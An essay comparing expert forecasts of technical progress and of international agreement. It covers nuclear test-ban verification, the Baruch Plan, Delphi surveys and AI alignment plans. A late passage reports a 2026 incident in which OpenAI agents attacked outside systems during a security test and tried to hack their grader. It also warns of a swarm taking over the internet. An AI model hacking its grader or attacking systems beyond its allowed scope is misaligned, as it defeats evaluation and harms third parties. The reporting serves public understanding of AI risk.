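The replacements created another problem, as Weinberg had said technological fixes tend to do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), including HFC-134a, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase them down. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

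### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

In negotiations over nuclear tests, engineers instead had to judge whether cheating could be detected. The talks began because of fallout. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew, and by 1957 both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban. Sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal an explosion in the air, and sound would reveal one in the sea. A deep underground explosion might be detectable at a distance only as a tremor, which could be mistaken for a small earthquake.

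Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, follow the dispute over those tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused to send scientists to discuss them, saying that a ban was a political matter. He gave way, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a force of 1.7 kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

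The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which was the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the ground at every distant station should move up first, whereas an earthquake should make it drop first at some stations. The harder it is to see that first movement, the more stations a network needs. Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

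The experts agreed on a version of Penney's network on 21 August. It would leave between 20 and 100 doubtful events a year that might need on-site inspection. Their technical finding, based largely on one explosion, made a treaty look possible, and the next day President Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year.

Others still expected failure or cheating. Time reported that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the prospects for the talks were dim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* pointed out that the experts' own figures meant two to eight suspicious tremors a month, and predicted that neither side could be sure the other was obeying. Edward Teller complained that the conference had ignored deliberate evasion, and wrote that "the bootlegger has a great advantage" in a contest with the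 police.

### New data and muffled explosions

More tests in Nevada that October, the Hardtack II series, seemed to prove the doubters right. Their signals were weaker than the experts had expected from the Rainier data, so perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes would look like a bomb of any given size. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that Penney's network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old. The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported that the Soviet side refused for most of the year to study the new data, calling them an attempt to sabotage the talks.

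Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then showed how a government might cheat. If it set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the rock would spring back instead of cracking, and the signal might shrink by as much as a factor of 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely, but even that would make a 50-kiloton bomb look like a 5-kiloton one. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, helped present the theory to Soviet scientists. He recalled that they "seemed stunned" that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

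Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, gave Congress the most pessimistic estimates. The table compares his 1959 figures with what scientists later found.

| Question | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a good network reliably detects | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Size of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |
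| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that look like a 5-kiloton bomb | 100 to 500 | About zero |

The third row shows how much a small technical error could matter. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that threshold the next month. The Americans thought it would allow Soviet tests of up to about 20 kilotons. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the explosive force in kilotons, which gives about 19 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.75. The formula that later fitted the main Soviet test site, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, gives 2.5 kilotons, so the threshold would have limited tests there to about an eighth of what the Americans expected.

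Romney's estimates look worse with hindsight than they did in 1959 because the later findings drew on better instruments and better ways to identify an explosion. Scientists developed many of these because of the dispute. American funding for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. A government panel recommended about $18 million, which the government provided. By the late 1960s scientists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that scientists could have monitored a ban about ten times better with the network.

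### From a full ban to a partial one

The American negotiating position closely followed these technical judgements. In 1958, when the experts were confident, Eisenhower opened talks on ending all tests. In April 1959, after the Hardtack tests and Latter's theory, he suggested banning only the tests that seemed easy to police, those in the air and the sea. The threshold proposal of 1960 was an attempt to extend the ban to the larger underground tests.

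The quarrel over inspections depended on the same figures. The Americans wanted to inspect about 30% of unidentified tremors, which they thought would mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, implying roughly 67 such tremors there annually. The Soviet Union offered three visits because it suspected inspectors of spying. The gap would have mattered much less if both sides had known how few tremors would remain unidentified once the science improved. Cost estimates also made agreement look harder. A study for the Pentagon put the cost of 21 control posts in the Soviet Union at $1–5 billion, partly because it included large airfields and icebreakers. Within weeks, officials rejected the estimate as inflated.

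Politics also influenced the technical arguments. People who wanted to keep testing, such as Teller, had reason to look for ways to cheat, and people who wanted a ban had reason to play them down. Better seismology would not have settled the dispute over Berlin or prevented the anger over the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, ending a voluntary pause of almost three years. It announced this openly, so better detection would not have preserved the pause.

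In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in ten days on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Teller told senators that the treaty would endanger the country, but they approved it by 80 votes to 19. None of the three governments has since carried out a test that the treaty bans. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

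Those who feared cheating were therefore too pessimistic about the partial ban, although it banned only what was easy to detect. Wiesner, York and others hoped it would be a first step out of the arms race, which proved too optimistic, at least for a generation. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

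This history fits asymmetric optimism badly. American specialists were too pessimistic about the technical problem, verification, and their pessimism made a political agreement look less feasible than it might have been. An outsider who heard only their conclusion, that the Soviet Union could cheat under a full ban, could easily have taken it for a judgement about trust between governments, though much of it was a technical judgement about earthquakes.

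### The full ban that never came into force

Negotiators resumed work on a complete test ban in 1994, after the Cold War. India blocked agreement at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where every member had to consent, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international group of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual way to finish such a negotiation.

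The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty had a serious flaw, because it could come into force only when 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had already said that her country would not sign it then or later, and 30 years on it still has not. President Clinton signed for the United States with the pen that Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents said that nobody could reliably detect small or muffled tests. Russia ratified it and then withdrew its ratification in 2023.

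The detection network worked well where people could check its results. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than one kiloton. But it can't rule out every very small explosion, so a government that insists on certainty can always find a reason to refuse a test ban.

Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the test ban treaty in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), a statement from CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network. The countries that haven't ratified matter more. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China still refuse, and that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny. IPPNW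 says every country that signed is complying. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a shortage of money threatens the monitoring.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not come into force in the 30 years since 1996, but governments have mostly kept to its ban anyway. North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since India and Pakistan tested in 1998. A single open test by a major power could quickly end this restraint. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicted in 1996 that the treaty would not come into force would have been badly wrong to conclude that the great powers would go on testing as before.

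### The plan to share the atom

The earliest of these proposals was also the most ambitious. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and a government committee asked a group of advisers how to stop other countries from building them. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did much of the thinking. The group concluded that inspections alone would fail because making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a country intended.

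The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous factories. This would make inspection easier, because any such factory in national hands would break the rules, whatever its purpose. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other governments would have months of warning before it had a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added a demand that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards.

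In December the UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, describes haggling that lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, after which there was little left to negotiate. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

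Each side had good reason to fear the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners and stopped its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and its allies held most of the votes. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs, its one great advantage, with no way to check what Stalin was doing. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he may never have been willing to accept any control. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous American offer could have succeeded.

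A technical misjudgement made compromise less attractive. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had run the Manhattan Project, was far too pessimistic about how quickly Soviet engineers could build a bomb. He thought they might need as long as 20 years, while many of the project's scientists expected only a few. It took four years from 1945, which gives Groves's forecast a delay ratio of 0.2. Someone who expected the American monopoly to last until the 1960s had much less reason to bargain it away.

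Many of the scientists, by contrast, were too hopeful about agreement. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to try to prevent an arms race, and hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists campaigned for international control after the war. Some may have thought agreement unlikely but worth pursuing. Oppenheimer later said that he had given up hope on the day Truman appointed Baruch, though he didn't say so publicly at the time. Either way, they treated a very hard coordination problem much as Grace wants people to treat slowing down AI, and their efforts failed.

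Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. A government can back a plan because it expects a rival to reject it and take the blame. They also found that secrecy can do harm, that technical experts need political skill to have any influence, and that governments mostly acted without a clear strategy.

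BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation of how a plan as extreme as the Baruch Plan became official policy. In their account, the technology was spectacularly disruptive, the war had left people feeling that the old order had broken down, and people had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

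### Conditions that help agreement

The table sets out what helped or hindered each agreement and how well people at the time judged its chances.

| | Ozone, 1987 | Partial test ban, 1963 | Full test ban, 1996 | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that had to agree | A few large producing countries at first | Three | 44 named countries | Two above all |
| Verifiability | Fairly easy, since few factories made CFCs | Easy from a distance | Good, except for very small or muffled tests | Very hard without foreign control of mines and factories |
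| Substitutes | Ready for some uses, close for others | Testing underground | Computer models and laboratory experiments, for countries that had them | None for the bomb |
| Gain from defecting | Small for most countries | Small | Larger for countries developing new weapons | Possibly decisive |
| Visible harm | The Antarctic hole, though its cause was still uncertain | Fallout | Less obvious once tests were underground | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
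| Expectations at the time | Too gloomy, by Benedick's later account, with no odds | Too gloomy about cheating, too hopeful about what would follow | Right that India would refuse, no clear forecast that countries would stop testing anyway | Many scientists too hopeful, sceptics right |
| Result | Every country joined, and CFCs almost disappeared | The three signatories kept it | Not in force, mostly obeyed | Failed |

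The Baruch Plan addressed the most visible harm and needed the consent of the fewest parties, yet it failed. Those conditions can help, but they were not enough when one side might gain a decisive advantage by cheating and the other could not detect it. The partial test ban succeeded in the middle of the Cold War largely because negotiators left out everything that was hard to verify. It also let the superpowers continue developing weapons through underground tests.

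Substitutes therefore helped with both of the clear successes. Replacing CFCs removed the harm, while underground testing removed most of the fallout but allowed the arms race to continue. Governments found the test ban treaty easy to accept partly because they had to give up so little. Someone who counts both as equal victories for diplomacy will overestimate how often agreements succeed when they require states to give up something they want.

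Four cases can't show how much weight each condition deserves, especially since people remember these four for their dramatic results. Technical work also changes the conditions. Seismologists made a full test ban easier to verify within a decade, and chemists made the CFC phase-out cheaper within about five years. A judgement that an agreement is infeasible may be correct when made but out of date a few years later, so it is worth checking whether it rests on what governments want or on what inspectors could detect at the time.

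## Exercises in which experts forecast both kinds of problem

The fusion physicists of 1958 and the ozone negotiators of 1986 differed in both generation and profession, so a gap between their forecasts could have several causes. Surveys that cover reactors and treaties in the same year, using the same method and often at the same institution, remove some of these differences. Unusual optimism that year, or a method that favours early dates, should affect both sets of forecasts, so any remaining gap is more likely to reflect how experts see the two kinds of problem. Few such surveys exist, and the most useful one is more than sixty years old.

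### The RAND survey of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes RAND's Delphi survey of 82 people. The survey supplied nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's study, in which only 18% of the survey's forecasts succeeded. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and nine social scientists. About half worked for RAND or advised it. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part.

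Six panels dealt with scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel began by listing inventions the world needed and might get within fifty years. Its members then estimated when each invention would arrive. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought the chance of arrival had reached 50%, and published the median of those years. In later rounds, people whose answers were far from the majority's had to explain them.

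The dates could shift by decades between rounds. The panel first expected widespread use of personality-changing drugs by 2050, then by 2000, and finally by 1983. Some of that shift came from rewording the question, so the final dates are less precise than they look.

The table lists three technical forecasts alongside five items that depended on governments. It gives a range of dates for automated highways because the automation panel's list is in date order, and automated highways appear between a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests (1990) and a direct link between brain and computer (2010).

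| Item | Median date | Position in December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station | At least 2.8 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Vaccines still protect against particular diseases | At least 2.1 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis since 2020, no network of automated highways | At least 1.3 for the highways, even from the latest date |
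| International agreements guaranteeing everyone certain economic minimums | 2024 | No such agreement | At least 1.0 |
| US-Soviet agreement to seek peace and restrain the spread of nuclear weapons | None | Both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Cannot be scored |
| US-Soviet arms control agreements | None | First limits on long-range missiles in 1972 | Cannot be scored |
| Standing UN police force, free of the veto | None | Never created | Cannot be scored |
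| Stronger UN, leading to a world government | None | Never created | Cannot be scored |

An event should fail to happen by its 50% date about half the time, so one missed date is weak evidence of overconfidence. But Gordon and Helmer also asked three panels, including those on science and automation, when they would be 90% confident that an event would have happened. For events due by 2000, that date was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. A panel that put fusion 22 years away would therefore have been 90% confident of it by roughly 2004. The same ratio gives about 2018 for general immunisation. Neither had happened by those dates, which is much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

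These examples exaggerate the panels' errors, because two of them are famous for not having happened. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) credits the survey with foreseeing artificial organs, widely available oral contraception and automatic translation. The panels also expected a worldwide system of communication satellites to be in place in 1968, and one was complete in 1969. But they also expected that by 2000 people would be landing on Mars and mining the Moon, and that regional weather control would be past the experimental stage.

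The one dated forecast of an international agreement has also missed its date, but only just. Half the automation panel's members gave dates between 2018 and 2100. The panels expected technology to come first, with factories making protein and farmers using the oceans on a large scale by 2000, a generation before governments agreed to share the proceeds. Gordon and Helmer warned of an "ominous gap" between the food the world could produce and the food people would actually get. This looks like the attitude Grace criticises, but so far the cautious forecast of the agreement has been more accurate than the confident forecasts of the technology.

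### What the war-prevention panel expected

The war-prevention panel suggested 42 ways to make a major war less likely, then judged how desirable each was, how well it would work and how likely it was to happen. The panel gave no dates for these proposals, and Gordon and Helmer summarised most of its judgements as high, medium or low.

The panel's top three proposals scored high on all three counts: larger conventional forces in the West, better protection for command systems and retaliatory weapons, and weapons on both sides that could survive an attack and so did not need to be fired first. Each side could do its part without signing an agreement. The panel thought a US-Soviet agreement to restrain nuclear spread would be highly effective but gave it only a medium chance, and it thought a UN police force was no more likely.

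The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed four years later, but one success doesn't show that "medium" was too pessimistic, and the ratings had no deadline. Another proposal on the list, to settle the division of Germany on terms that West Germany would accept and that let the country belong to NATO, was achieved in 1990. A forecast that this was unlikely would have been right with a ten-year deadline but would have looked wrong with a thirty-year one.

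Some members objected to proposals for reasons unrelated to feasibility. One viewed world government with "the utmost distrust" because people would have nowhere to flee if it became oppressive. Another had become more optimistic about reaching an understanding with the Soviet Union, even without a treaty, but added, "Only for God's sake leave Germany divided!"

The panel also estimated the chance of another major war, with a median of 10% within ten years and 20% or 25% within 25 years (Gordon and Helmer give both figures for the longer period). No third world war followed, which was the more likely outcome under either figure. Members answered the question in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Nobody who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the typical person cut it by a fifth. Gordon and Helmer suspected that events in between were responsible. One was the partial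 test ban, so an agreement may have quickly made the panel more optimistic.

One respondent to Gordon and Helmer's survey wrote that scientists seemed to feel that "we can solve any precisely formulated problem", and that this contrasted strangely with the lack of confidence among "humanists" in man's future. That is close to the claim that engineers and other people see the future differently. The survey can't test this, because Gordon and Helmer did not publish the engineers' answers separately from the economists' or the writers'.

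Comparing the panels poses a similar difficulty. The dates for fusion and the ratings of treaties came mostly from different groups, although some people volunteered answers to other panels' questions. The war-prevention panel could be cautious and the science panel hopeful even if each member judged both kinds of problem alike. Gordon and Helmer also regretted not setting up a panel on international relations.

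### Forecasts of how people would behave

Other parts of the survey better indicate whether the respondents were gloomy about society in general. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion in 2100, which the world reached in 2022. Its forecasts were well below a simple extension of past growth. Members named acceptance of birth control as a main influence on population, and their answers varied more on this than on medical progress or food.

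If the experts expected couples to choose smaller families sooner than they did, they were too optimistic about changing the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, the kind of change Weinberg thought hardest to bring about. They may instead have underestimated how far medicine would cut deaths, which would be pessimism about technology. Either error is the opposite of what asymmetric optimism predicts.

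The automation panel expected a universal language to develop from automated communication by 2000. English has spread, but most people still do not speak it. The panel also considered ten ways of dealing with unemployment caused by machines. Almost all the panelists thought the problem was very serious, and a third expected social upheaval, but most thought suitable measures would prevent severe disruption.

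| Measure | Desirability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining people who lose their jobs | Moderate to high | High |
| Two years of compulsory education after high school | Moderate | Moderate |
| A law shortening the working week by 20% | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Laws protecting household and service jobs from automation | Negative | Minor |

The United States has adopted neither the compulsory two years nor the shorter week, so the panel looks too optimistic about legislation. But automation didn't cause the lasting mass unemployment the panel feared, which removed much of the reason for those laws. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel tended to think desirable measures were also effective and likely, across all ten measures. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, although governments also have a reason to adopt measures that work and that people want.

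### What extra effort was supposed to achieve

Two of the RAND panels answered something close to a question about tractability. Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel when each system would be ready if work continued as it was, and when under a crash programme. For more than half the systems, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait.

Gordon and Helmer asked the war-prevention panel how much the risk of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures each member favoured. The panel's median estimate of the risk fell by 75% for the next ten years and by 70% for the next 25. Those figures overstate what the typical member believed, because they compare the group's median estimates with and without the measures. Gordon and Helmer also calculated each member's own reduction, and the median was 25% for ten years and 33% for 25 years. They still considered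 this strong evidence of optimism.

Both panels therefore thought that extra effort would achieve a good deal. Their answers are hard to compare, since halving the wait for a weapon isn't obviously more or less than cutting the risk of war by a third. The second answer also isn't purely about diplomacy, because the measures that members favoured included military ones. No one can fully check either answer, because we can't observe what would happen both with and without the extra effort. But nothing in these answers suggests that the respondents thought work on preventing war was hopeless.

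The weapons panel's last round also shows how much political decisions can add to a technical forecast's uncertainty. The panel had to give a single date for each system, which meant guessing whether a crash programme would happen. Its forecasts became about 30% less precise, measured by the spread of members' answers. Fusion planners in 1976 avoided this guess by giving a separate date for each level of funding.

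### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

Japan has run large Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, looking about thirty years ahead. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports how the first five turned out. They covered 4,320 topics in all, though many appeared in more than one survey. At the end of 2009, groups of experts judged that about 70% had come true at least in part.

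That figure measures something different from the RAND survey's 18%, which sounds much worse. The Japanese assessors did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, so a topic counted even if it came true decades late. Most of the topics they counted had come true only in part. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Japanese research organisation the Institute for Future Engineering, gives the results for each survey about twenty years after it took place.

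| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the questions rather than worse forecasting. Questions about the spread of a technology through society rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth, while the share about developing technology fell. According to the institute, topics about spread depend on social conditions, are hard to assess, and often end up as "partly realised". This makes the surveys harder to use as a test of asymmetric optimism, because many of the topics that needed people's cooperation are in the vaguest category.

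Results varied by field. Yokoo found high rates of at least partial success in health, life science, security and the environment, and a high rate of full success in information technology. Energy and transport did badly. Forecast dates for some topics in the weaker fields kept slipping. In the first survey, experts expected an integrated system for controlling city traffic by 1983, and later forecasts for similar goals were 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003. Dates also slipped in medicine. In every survey from the second to the fifth, experts predicted that ways to stop cancer spreading through the body were between 15 and 21 years away, and in the ninth, in 2009, the forecast was 2023.

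Biology also produced the clearest cases of too much caution. In the fifth survey, from 1992, experts expected 46 life-science topics to come true only after 2010. Assessors judged that 29 of them had already done so, at least in part, by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two of the topics forecast for after 2010 had come true early. Some of these assessments were generous, however. The assessors gave partial credit for "artificial intelligence technology" that imitated human thought, and for space tourism, which in 2009 was limited to a few very rich passengers on Russian rockets.

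### Why the Japanese forecasts failed

For each topic that had not come true, the assessors recorded whether the obstacle was a technical problem, a social problem, cost, a rival technology or a lack of demand. Technical problems were the most common reason overall and accounted for more than three quarters of the failures in medicine and health care. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine work. In communications, a different technology had often made the original idea pointless, as when the internet overtook a planned worldwide telephone network for data.

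Social obstacles were more common in the first two surveys, which had more topics about society. In the fifth survey, experts forecast that highly radioactive waste would be disposed of by 2009 and that organ transplants would reach the rate of Europe and the United States by 2001. The assessors attributed both failed forecasts to social problems. Engineers had ways to solidify and bury the waste, and surgeons could do the transplants, but the experts had expected the public to accept both sooner than it did.

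Those failures are evidence that the experts were too optimistic about coordination. If they had been systematically pessimistic about it, they would have set later dates for such topics, and social resistance would seldom have proved those dates too early. Most of the failures were technical, which fits the technical half of asymmetric optimism but may only reflect what the surveys asked. Most topics were inventions, and the public has no chance to reject an invention that does not yet work.

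The labels are also ambiguous. One topic was whether more than 70% of cancer patients would survive at least five years, and the assessors blamed technical difficulty, social problems and cost together. "Cost" can mean that engineers failed to make something cheap or that a government refused to pay. The assessors also judged with hindsight, and asking the original forecasters which obstacle they expected would have been more useful.

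A newer evaluation, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2022), reached almost the same total. It examined 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and found that about 70% had come true at least in part. Researchers first looked for press releases and news reports showing that a topic had come true, then asked specialists about the unclear cases and settled the results with experienced forecasters. The sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier assessors had marked as failures, which made the test slightly harder.

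The two evaluations agree, which suggests that the first result was not peculiar to one group of judges. But both used broad categories and gave credit for partial success. As with Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, judging whether the experts were overconfident would require their original confidence levels, not just the total.

### A tournament that asked for probabilities

Forecasts given as probabilities avoid that problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance of catastrophes over the coming century. They also answered questions about nearer events whose outcomes would soon be known.

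When the institute scored the early results in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

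All four measures track the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The error is in the opposite direction from RAND's fusion forecast, and optimism about one's own field doesn't explain it, because the people who knew AI best underestimated its progress. They were still more optimistic than the superforecasters and, like the more optimistic wind experts in 2015, closer to the truth. All four questions were about what machines could do, so the answers don't show whether the same people were also too pessimistic about what governments would agree to.

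## Forecasts about AI alignment and about international restraint on AI

That tournament's early results concern what AI can do. People have also made forecasts about the two routes Grace compared, making AI safe and agreeing to slow it down. Most of these forecasts are recent, and few gave both a date and a probability, so events have tested only some of them.

### The four-year plan to solve alignment

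In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years.

In 2023, companies aligned their models mainly by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for the ones people liked. OpenAI expected this to fail once models could do things that people could not evaluate. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said his team at OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use many copies of it to solve the rest of the problem. To check that the first one was trustworthy, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge its work. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to find out whether its tests detected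 them.

OpenAI called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem" and wrote that it was "optimistic", though success was not guaranteed. It had a reason to sound hopeful because it was also trying to recruit researchers. OpenAI also wrote that the world would need new institutions to govern AI, but it set no deadline for them.

The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received that much.

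The deadline is July 2027, so the forecast has not yet failed. OpenAI's demanding test for success included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved, and with seven months left, many of them are far from convinced. Like the American fusion plan of 1976, the forecast depended on resources that never fully arrived. This is a weaker excuse for OpenAI, because it controlled the resources itself. It had also expected many other teams to contribute, and other companies did keep working on alignment.

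Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees, set a narrower goal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become something like a medical scanner for advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The company's goal was therefore more ambitious than Amodei's forecast for the mature technology. Neither date has passed. Scoring the 2027 goal will require deciding what counts as "most" problems, since nobody has a complete list.

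### How today's models behave

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems during a security test, which alarmed even people who expect alignment to succeed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that tried to hack the system grading its work. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast falls due between March and September 2027, but it covers only what such a swarm "could" do. The warning may also prevent the outcome it describes, if companies act on it.

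### Why faster progress does not make alignment easier

AI has improved faster than the tournament's forecasters expected, but this does not show that experts are too pessimistic about technical problems in general, including alignment. Companies can measure capability with tests that have known answers, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and can train a model until it passes. Alignment also requires a model to behave well when nobody can check the answer, the case that worried OpenAI in 2023.

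Fast AI progress also leaves less time for alignment. Suppose an expert thinks alignment will take six years and dangerous AI will take ten. If dangerous AI arrives after four years instead, alignment will be two years late, even if the expert was right about how hard it is. Such a delay could be disastrous, whereas finishing early would do no harm.

The best argument for hope is that AI will speed up alignment research too. In the same example, suppose AI doubles the speed of alignment research from the end of the second year. The remaining four years of work then take two, and alignment is finished just in time. But if half the remaining work is checking, which people can only do at their old speed, it takes three years and alignment is finished a year late.

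Current models are also more useful for alignment research than earlier ones. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

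Relying on AI's help has two main problems. The same systems also speed up work on capabilities, so they may not give alignment any advantage. Researchers would also have to trust the AI's results. A model that has learned to get high ratings from its grader might produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong, and researchers have no equivalent of a proof checker that would always catch the errors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way "nebulous". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

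### Researchers who changed their minds

Alignment researchers disagree even when they work for the same company. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, published an essay called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned, but that the hardest problems would come with systems that people could no longer oversee. In January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, published an essay called *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. Both men thought the problem was unsolved, and they differed mainly in how much encouragement they took from current models.

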